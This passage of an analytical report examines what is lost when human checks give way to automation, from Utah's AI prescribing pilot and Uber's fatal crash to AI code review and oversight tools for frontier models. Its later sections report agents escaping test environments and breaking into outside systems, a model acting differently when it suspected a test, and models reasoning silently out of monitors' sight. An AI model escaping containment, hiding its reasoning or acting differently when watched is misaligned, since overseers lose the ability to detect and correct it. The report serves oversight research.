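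The number of patients treated without serious harm limits how safe we can conclude a treatment is. If a treatment seriously harms a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no serious harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest rate of harm still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is about 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 patients without serious harm, the upper limit is about 3 percent. After 500, it is about 0.6 percent, or one patient in 167.

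The table shows how often the pilot would have a clean record at various true rates of serious harm.

| True rate | No harm in 100 patients | No harm in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The pilot would almost certainly reveal a system that seriously harmed one patient in 50. It would probably not detect a rate of one in 1,000, which could mean serious harm to 100 people if the company went on to treat 100,000. To rule out that rate, the company would need to treat about 3,000 patients without serious harm. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first serious accident there.

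These limits also slightly favor the pilot. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription, so a lack of injuries would reflect their checks as well as the AI's performance. If the second stage ends at the 500th patient, only 400 people will have received prescriptions that nobody approved first, and the upper limit rises to 0.75 percent. Harms that develop slowly may also not appear before the first two stages end. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, but the deeper tissue damage in the first Yakima patient took six to eight months to develop. If the AI mistook an early skin cancer for acne, the error might well go unnoticed through both stages.

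The first 100 cases are more useful for measuring disagreement, which is much more common than injury. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the system barely passes, but the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10 percent. How much that matters depends on what the disagreements are about, since two competent dermatologists might choose different creams. A physician can also agree with a mistaken prescription.

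Sampling in the final stage is good at finding common errors but slow to find rare ones. If the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000, it makes two dangerous errors a month. A 10 percent sample would include one of these every five months on average, and the AI would make about ten in that time. The company's promise to review every side effect helps if patients notice the harm and report it.

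There is still a reasonable case for the pilot. The rule of three gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and doctors have decades of experience with acne treatments. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not offer oral medicines or treat severe acne. A physician who reviews a prescription a few days later can often stop a cream from doing much damage, so for slow harms the pilot mostly delays the check rather than removing it. Nolla also argues that many patients would otherwise wait a long time or get no care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, which gives it a financial reason to be careful.

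Utah had already tried withdrawing physician review in stages, with a Doctronic system that renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 percent after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they find no errors in the first 250, the error rate for the class could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the evidence about any single drug in the class is weaker.

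The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Where Doctronic's system and the clinicians disagreed, the company rated the risk as moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and a licensed practitioner was still authorising every prescription renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes similarly favourable results after five months.

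Utah's medical licensing board nevertheless challenged the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state refused to suspend it, finding that the system was operating safely and noting that licensed physicians oversaw the current phase. This oversight was a good reason to let the current phase continue, but it cannot justify the later phases, in which most renewals go out without a physician's approval.

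It is also unclear how federal law applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review before use. In July 2026, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal programme.

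Utah officials have since drafted a law on clinical AI with a stricter standard for human review. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). By that definition, meaningful review in the Nolla pilot ends with the hundredth patient, although a physician will still look at every case up to the 500th.

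## Test drivers, moderators and code reviewers replaced by AI

In autumn 2017, Uber removed the second person from its self-driving test cars. About five months later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had not needed anyone's approval for the change, and Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing such cars on public roads. In Utah's acne pilot, by contrast, the company needs the state's written approval before it can scale back physicians' checks of the AI.

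### Uber's second operator

Until September 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's test cars. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat alongside with a laptop, followed the car's planned path and noted anything unusual. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber then fitted a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. Uber called this an operational decision that let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

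The tablet was a reasonable replacement for the tagger's laptop, but nothing replaced the tagger as a second person watching the road. The NTSB said this second operator could spot a hazard and act on it, and that their presence reminded the driver what the job was. The remaining operator also had to take over entering notes, which meant looking away from the road.

The car's automatic safeguards were weak too. The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warnings and emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Uber's software could brake automatically, but engineers had restricted it to avoid reacting to false alarms. If preventing a collision required braking harder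 than 0.71 g (slowing by about 7 metres per second every second), the software waited for one second, which also gave the operator time to take over. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk.

1. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.
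2. With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an imminent collision, and the one-second wait began.
3. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and started a gradual slowdown.
4. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid it.

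The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software registered the emergency. Braking at 0.71 g from that moment would still have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, if the brakes had acted instantly. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement with the factory system, which avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre's track tests gave similar results.

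Uber could check on its operators through a camera facing the driver's seat in each car, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a violation. Uber also encouraged operators to report each other. Once they worked alone, no colleague was in the car to report them, so removing the second operator probably made the camera less useful. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. That night, she was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads.

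The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and a lack of measures against complacency, which tends to grow as automation fails less often, among the contributing factors. It did not list the removal of the second operator, although it found that this reduced the safety margin. The Southall inquiry made a similar distinction. The NTSB did not estimate how likely a second operator was to have prevented the crash, and a tagger might have been typing at the wrong moment. But it is hard to imagine an operator following a television show for a whole trip with a colleague in the next seat. The case belongs in class 1 for the task of watching the road.

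Uber stopped testing the next day and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. The second person's job now included monitoring the road. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and settled which system took priority. This work took nine months at most, so Uber could have solved the incompatibility before it cut the crew.

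### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. Later that month it published a safety paper covering 6.1 million miles driven with a trained operator and 65,000 miles without one. Whenever an operator had taken over, Waymo's engineers simulated what the car would have done without the takeover. They counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation because the operator had taken over.

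This is a direct estimate of how much the human adds (h in the break-even sum), which neither side had in the disputes over train crews. But it relies on the simulation to predict how other road users would have behaved. The 65,000 driverless miles were far too few to measure the risk of serious injury. By January 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and its researchers reported far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The later record is much stronger evidence for class 4 than what Waymo had when the operators left.

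Tesla removed its on-board safety monitors gradually. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that the company's robotaxis in Austin had dropped them. Seven months later, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the founder of a website tracking the cars, described signs that the whole Austin service was running without monitors. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) was similarly cautious. So for a time the fleet apparently included cars with and without monitors. That could have allowed a comparison like the one between Boeing 737s with two-person and three-person crews, provided that both groups of cars drove on similar roads.

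On September 3, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven one million unsupervised miles. The total had been 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, said the two announcements were six weeks apart. The fleet had therefore driven more than 60 percent of its unsupervised miles in the previous two months.

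A million miles of driving is enough to reveal a car that crashes often, but it provides almost no evidence about the car's death rate. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a million miles without a death is compatible with a rate of up to 300 per 100 million, or 250 times the national average. Tesla would need about 250 million miles without a death to rule out a rate worse than that average.

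Crash reports are more informative, but harder to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, analysed federal data in November and found that robotaxi crashes had risen faster than miles driven. The service was also expanding to new cities, so the rise could partly reflect unfamiliar or busier roads. The same analysis counted five interventions by remote operators. Like the tram attendant in the control room, a remote operator will usually react too late when a child runs into the road. Tesla's replacement is in daily service, but on this evidence the company has not shown that it is as safe as a car with a human monitor.

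### Meta's product reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, used to have staff examine new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate. A feature could not launch until the reviewers approved it. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments.

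Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire, and an AI system usually gives an instant decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, for example those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether a project gets a human review.

Meta said it wanted to simplify decision-making and was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues" and auditing the automated decisions. If nine in ten launches are routine, this is a sensible use of reviewers' time. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and violent content.

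The main weakness is how projects reach a human reviewer. A reviewer who sees every project can notice a danger the team missed. Under the new process, a team that missed the danger will probably describe its project as routine, and the AI has only the team's answers to work from. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises.

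In October 2025, about five months after the plan became public, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes an internal memo in which Michel Protti, the compliance chief for Meta's products, attributed the cuts to the move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent automated process. Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* also attributes them to technology that was already handling routine work. Meta therefore followed a better order than the FAA, which cut specialists at its flight service stations while the automation was still late.

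*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, March 2026) said that AI was helping teams deal with potential problems before launch "faster and more accurately". Speed is easy to measure, but to measure accuracy, Meta could send a random sample of projects through both AI and human review, without telling the human reviewers what the AI had decided, and count the serious risks each missed.

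### Content moderators

Meta has also been replacing the people who decide whether posts and advertisements break its rules. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that language models had taken over about half of that year's requests for human review and that the change could save billions of dollars a year. Human review of some types of content could fall by more than 90 percent. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, makes a much larger claim by applying the figure to review staff as a whole.

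Unlike most of the employers in the railway cases, Meta has reported measured results. In November 2026 it said that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content, and found 10 percent more actual violations. But employees said the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the original Guardian report, which describes "skeleton teams" that had sometimes lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

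Both accounts could be accurate, because an average can improve while some users get a worse service. For example, human moderators might make mistakes at the same rate in every language. If AI made 20 percent fewer mistakes in the languages that account for 90 percent of decisions, but 50 percent more in the rest, total mistakes would fall by 13 percent. Error rates for each language would show whether this is happening.

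Meta also pointed out that users can appeal. Appeals are a useful safeguard, and the company can learn from them where its AI goes wrong. But people have usually handled appeals, and employees said that mistakes had become harder to fix as teams shrank. If users give up on appealing, the company will record fewer of the AI's errors.

A good non-financial argument for removing moderators is that the work exposes them to disturbing material every day. This is a reason to automate review of the worst material first, even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate. It doesn't apply to the staff who settle appeals over satire or political speech.

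In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk, saying that automation already carried out more than 85 percent of its removals of rule-breaking posts. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful posts stay up or how many harmless ones are removed. TikTok was also moving some of the work to other offices and outside contractors, so AI was only part of the replacement.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a failure at Instagram, where an AI system directly guarded access to accounts. Anyone could take over an account, including Barack Obama's, by asking a bot to replace the email address on it. The newsletter links the failure to a period of low morale at Meta. The company had also planned much larger AI-related layoffs but did not carry them out.

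### Human review of AI-written code

At software companies, a colleague normally reviews each proposed change to a program, called a pull request, before it goes live. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this check at a company of several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

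The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then it was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

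These percentages understate the change because they apply to a much larger total. The table combines the percentages with the growth in volume, so its figures are approximate.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that went through without any human review rose about ninefold.

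No obvious harm followed. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after completing an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same code repository. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects, outages and problems that make code harder to maintain. Developers also reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so the reversal rate does not reflect security holes that nobody has found yet.

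AI review may well be catching much of what people used to catch, and it can read every change without fatigue. But it may not be an independent check, because a reviewing model similar to the one that wrote the change may misinterpret a requirement in the same way.

According to a Google DeepMind figure from October 2026, about 88 percent of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that people remain involved in its programming, but it doesn't measure how well they check the code, because a developer who tells an AI what to build has steered the change even if nobody reads the result. A manager who wants to know how well people check the code would need to measure review separately.

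### How volume weakens a check

Human review became thinner at the company in the study, though nobody abolished it. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but a reviewer with more changes to review has less time for each.

Let c be the share of defects that a reviewer catches with the usual amount of time, and f the fraction of that time now available. If each extra minute gives the same chance of finding a defect that is still there, the share caught becomes

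1 − (1 − c)^f.

Suppose a reviewer handles 40 changes a month, spends half an hour on each and catches 60 percent of defects. If one change in ten has a defect, the reviewer misses 1.6 defects a month. If the load then doubles to 80 changes and the time for each falls to 15 minutes, the reviewer catches about 37 percent and misses five defects a month. The number of missed defects has tripled, although a person still approves every change.

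The median pull request in the study also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If total review time per person stayed the same, reviewers would have had less than a third as much time for each line.

A reviewer can respond by reading a few changes carefully and approving the rest with little scrutiny, which works well if the dangerous changes are easy to recognise. Late in the study, the company formalised part of this by allowing some changes to be approved automatically after AI review. This is more honest than requiring people to sign off on changes they don't have time to check, and it lets managers decide in advance which changes always need human review.

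Overall waiting times can mislead managers into thinking that reviewers have caught up. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped review with written human comments. Among pull requests that did receive such comments, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, down from at least 114 at the peak but above the figure of about 63 before the surge.

Uber's remaining operator is an extreme case of the same problem. A person sat in the driver's seat, as the rules required, so a staff count would have shown the check in place. A supervisor who watched the camera recordings would have seen that it wasn't working. In code review, a company can get similar evidence by planting known defects in a few test changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should do this before AI takes over much of the work, so that it can compare later results with those from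 full human review.

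## AI released in expectation of better oversight tools

A company that hands code review to an AI system can compare it with the people who did the job before, but an AI developer cannot make that comparison for the model itself, because nobody has ever been able to look inside a large model and confirm that it is safe. Developers test how a model behaves, release it, and keep working on better ways to oversee it. Such a release belongs to class 6, activities that go ahead on the promise of a future safeguard, only if that promise is part of the reason for the release.

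The expected tools are mainly of two kinds, interpretability and monitoring. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. A monitor, often an AI model itself, watches another model's reasoning, actions or internal activity for signs of trouble. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

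### Three claims about future tools

Someone who talks hopefully about these tools may be claiming any of three things:

- The tools will come.
- They will come before anyone needs them.
- Releasing a model now is acceptable because they will come.

A person can believe that better oversight tools will be developed and still think it reckless to release a model without them. American medical regulators have openly justified early access to some devices by pointing to the evidence they expect to collect later. AI companies have been less explicit about justifying releases by the oversight tools they expect to have later.

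In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he "would bet strongly in favor" of interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within "5-10 years". But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist sooner, by 2026 or 2027, and he was "very concerned about deploying such systems without a better handle on interpretability".

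Five to ten years from that essay is 2030 to 2035, three to nine years after the systems Amodei was worried about. He wanted to narrow the gap with more research and with export controls on chips. The controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even a two-year lead would be shorter than the smallest gap of three years, though he also argued that partial progress makes a good outcome more likely. His essay argues for developing the tools faster and does not defend releasing models without them.

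OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, describes the company's principle of iterative deployment as studying systems in real use while it would "continuously refine safeguards as capabilities advance". This comes closer to justifying release by future tools, since it treats current safeguards as unfinished, but it doesn't claim that future safeguards excuse current gaps. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and their reasons were the benefits of AI and the value of competition.

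None of these statements says that release is acceptable because better tools are coming. The companies may still act as if they believed it, but a critic has to show that from what they did.

### Promises with dates

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to that point. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run many copies of it. In May 2024, less than a year after the team was formed, its two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it, moving the work to other groups. The original deadline, mid-2027, hasn't passed yet.

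| Promise | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core problems of controlling superintelligence | July 2027 | Team dissolved in May 2024 |
| Anthropic: interpretability that detects most problems in a model | 2027 | In use as a supplement to other checks |
| Anthropic: in-house testing that matches outside testers at finding ways round its safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |

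Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the completed goal. Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for getting past the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and it wanted an internal method at least as good at this as all those outsiders combined. It built an automated method and finished almost three months early.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 2027 goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Progress towards it is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can instead plant faults and count how many are found. Amodei described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. If investigators find 15 of 20 planted faults, they have found most of them, but faults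 that arise by themselves in training may be harder to spot than faults people thought of.

Identifying every concept in a model is difficult because the model processes text as long lists of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers trained a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to separate these mixtures into "features" that each correspond to something a person can name. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found around 3 percent.

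Sparse autoencoders were the field's biggest bet and did not live up to early expectations, according to a summary of podcaster Robert Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Much simpler tools called probes did surprisingly well. A probe multiplies each number in a model's internal activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is too high. It needs so little computation that it can run all the time, but someone has to decide in advance what it should look for.

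Both leading teams have since changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) described a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards solving particular safety problems. A year later, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change. The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. It now concentrates on work likely to help within 18 months, partly because full understanding has proved difficult and partly because colleagues need its help to investigate models that have already misbehaved.

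Lindsey's update also reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving workable. Anthropic runs monitors built on them in production, which puts them at the fourth stage of readiness, daily service. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also put probes into use by then to catch people misusing a model. Neither company designed its system to catch a model acting against its developer's wishes.

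*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts a result from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that shows what these tools can add to ordinary testing. In 100 scenarios designed to elicit a harmful action, the model never took it, but in more than 80 it wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers then weakened the internal signals that seemed to carry this suspicion. The model took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases, though the rate stayed below 5 percent under most settings. By the rule of three, finding no harmful actions in 100 independent cases suggests a rate below 3 percent, so the test alone would have been misleading. Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the worst result was no worse than the previous model's.

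A clean result from such tools is weaker evidence than a bad one. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". Nanda recommends it as one layer among several. Suppose a monitor misses 20 percent of dangerous acts and a probe misses 60 percent. If their misses are unrelated, only 12 percent of dangerous acts get past both. But if the probe misses everything the monitor misses, it adds nothing, and 20 percent still get past both.

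### Readable reasoning

While interpretability developed, companies relied heavily on the simpler method of monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that people or other systems can tell what it is doing.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry quotes OpenAI's report that its current monitor of written reasoning "would have caught the initial relevant activity" more than a day before the break-in. The monitor wasn't running at the time, like the train protection on the Southall express. Outside investigators later worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and Henry found no sign in their report or OpenAI's that anyone had examined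 the model's internal activity.

Researchers had already warned that written reasoning might not stay useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper from several companies and institutes, lists ways ordinary training could make this reasoning less readable or less faithful to how the model reaches its decisions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the paper included a request for developers to report any such loss.

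When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) credits the company with the disclosure but notes that it released the model anyway. The paper also cites press reports that Astra's design lets it do more reasoning without writing anything down, which OpenAI has not fully confirmed.

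A model that can solve only easy problems silently has to write out its steps on hard ones, so a monitor can read them. As models get better at silent reasoning, less of their reasoning is visible to a monitor. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without written steps, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about six minutes.

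UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In its tests, researchers told models to break out of weak simulated environments, and recent models went unnoticed more often than earlier ones. The institute had expected some of this. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of these properties were weakening faster than the team had anticipated.

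*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, examined two indirect measures of how easily a model can be monitored through its written reasoning: how much it can do without that reasoning, and how well it can control what the reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some design changes improved models' ability to work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over it. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will keep getting harder to monitor this way as developers scale them up. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had described models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring.

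This affects the second premise for early removal, that the replacement will work. Interpretability was supposed to add to the oversight that written reasoning already gave. If written reasoning becomes less informative, the new tools must first make up for that loss, and AISI says other methods cannot yet fully do so.

### Safety frameworks in 2026

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. In principle it prevents class 6 cases, because the company can't take any of these steps until the required safeguards are in place.

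Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. A new version in February 2026 removed the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did, and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace of development. It also added a roadmap of public goals, including the testing goal it has since completed. The roadmap makes progress easier to check, but missing a goal does not by itself delay a model.

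OpenAI added requirements, mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for computer security, the highest in OpenAI's framework. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. In November, it described a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

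Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to require a safety review of some models before large-scale internal use as well as before release. In its 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Davies and Bearman, the company called monitoring "more challenging compared to past models", although the written reasoning was still legible and informative. Google DeepMind disclosed the change, as OpenAI had. Disclosure is useful to outsiders, but a commitment to disclose is weaker than a commitment to hold a model back until monitoring recovers.

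The three frameworks did not all change in the same direction. Anthropic gave up a broad promise about the future, while OpenAI took on narrower duties that cover work already under way. A narrow duty can be worth more than a broad promise if the company keeps it when doing so is expensive.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did pause training twice in 2026. In August it paused some of its training for two weeks, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also reported. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

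During that second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. A full safety case has so far only been promised, though OpenAI has begun to use some of the parts.

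OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, reports that large training runs no longer have live internet access and that OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. It also reports that a central system can halt a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The job also stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

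The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, so they exclude the time it takes a person or a monitor to notice the problem. If noticing it takes six hours, a faster halt makes almost no difference. The halt's usefulness therefore depends on monitoring, which AISI and OpenAI both expect to get harder.

These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop expensive work without waiting for a law. But they were short and followed incidents. An eleven-day pause to fix containment does not show that a company would pause for two years until interpretability worked.

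In August, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its computer security exercises had acted against real people outside the exercise. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. It had made the changes by October. Making the restart depend on finished work is safer than setting a date, because the pause lasts longer if the work is late.

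### The companies' case for going ahead

The strongest reason to release models before better oversight tools exist is that developers learn from strong models in use. Lindsey's team has investigated real misbehaviour by current models, which nobody could have studied in older and weaker ones. Safeguards have also improved quickly between generations. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of a model from one generation and several hours for one from the next. That is about a 40-fold improvement, though the testers still found a way past every system they tested.

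Some tools also need strong models to build them. Anthropic uses AI to label the features it finds inside models, and its automated testing now outperforms hundreds of outside testers. If tool-building depends on newer models, a pause helps less than it seems to. Let W be the years of work the tools still need at the normal pace, and N the years until a model needs them. The model then goes without adequate tools for W − N years. If developers pause for P years and the tools meanwhile advance at a fraction r of their normal speed, the gap becomes

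W − N − rP.

Suppose the tools need four more years and the dangerous model is two years away. A one-year pause cuts the two-year gap to one year if work on the tools continues at full speed. If that work slows to a quarter of its speed without newer models, the gap shrinks by only three months. Pausing helps as long as some work on the tools continues, and a substantial amount probably would for now, because current models already contain plenty that researchers cannot explain. But the companies are right that a one-year pause does not automatically add a full year of safety work.

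Competition is the other main argument. If OpenAI holds back alone, it may lose customers, staff and influence to a rival with weaker safeguards. As with rival railways, a common rule would prevent much of this loss. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September. Getting them to agree may be hard. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls for international coordination, which matters because a rule that binds only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue.

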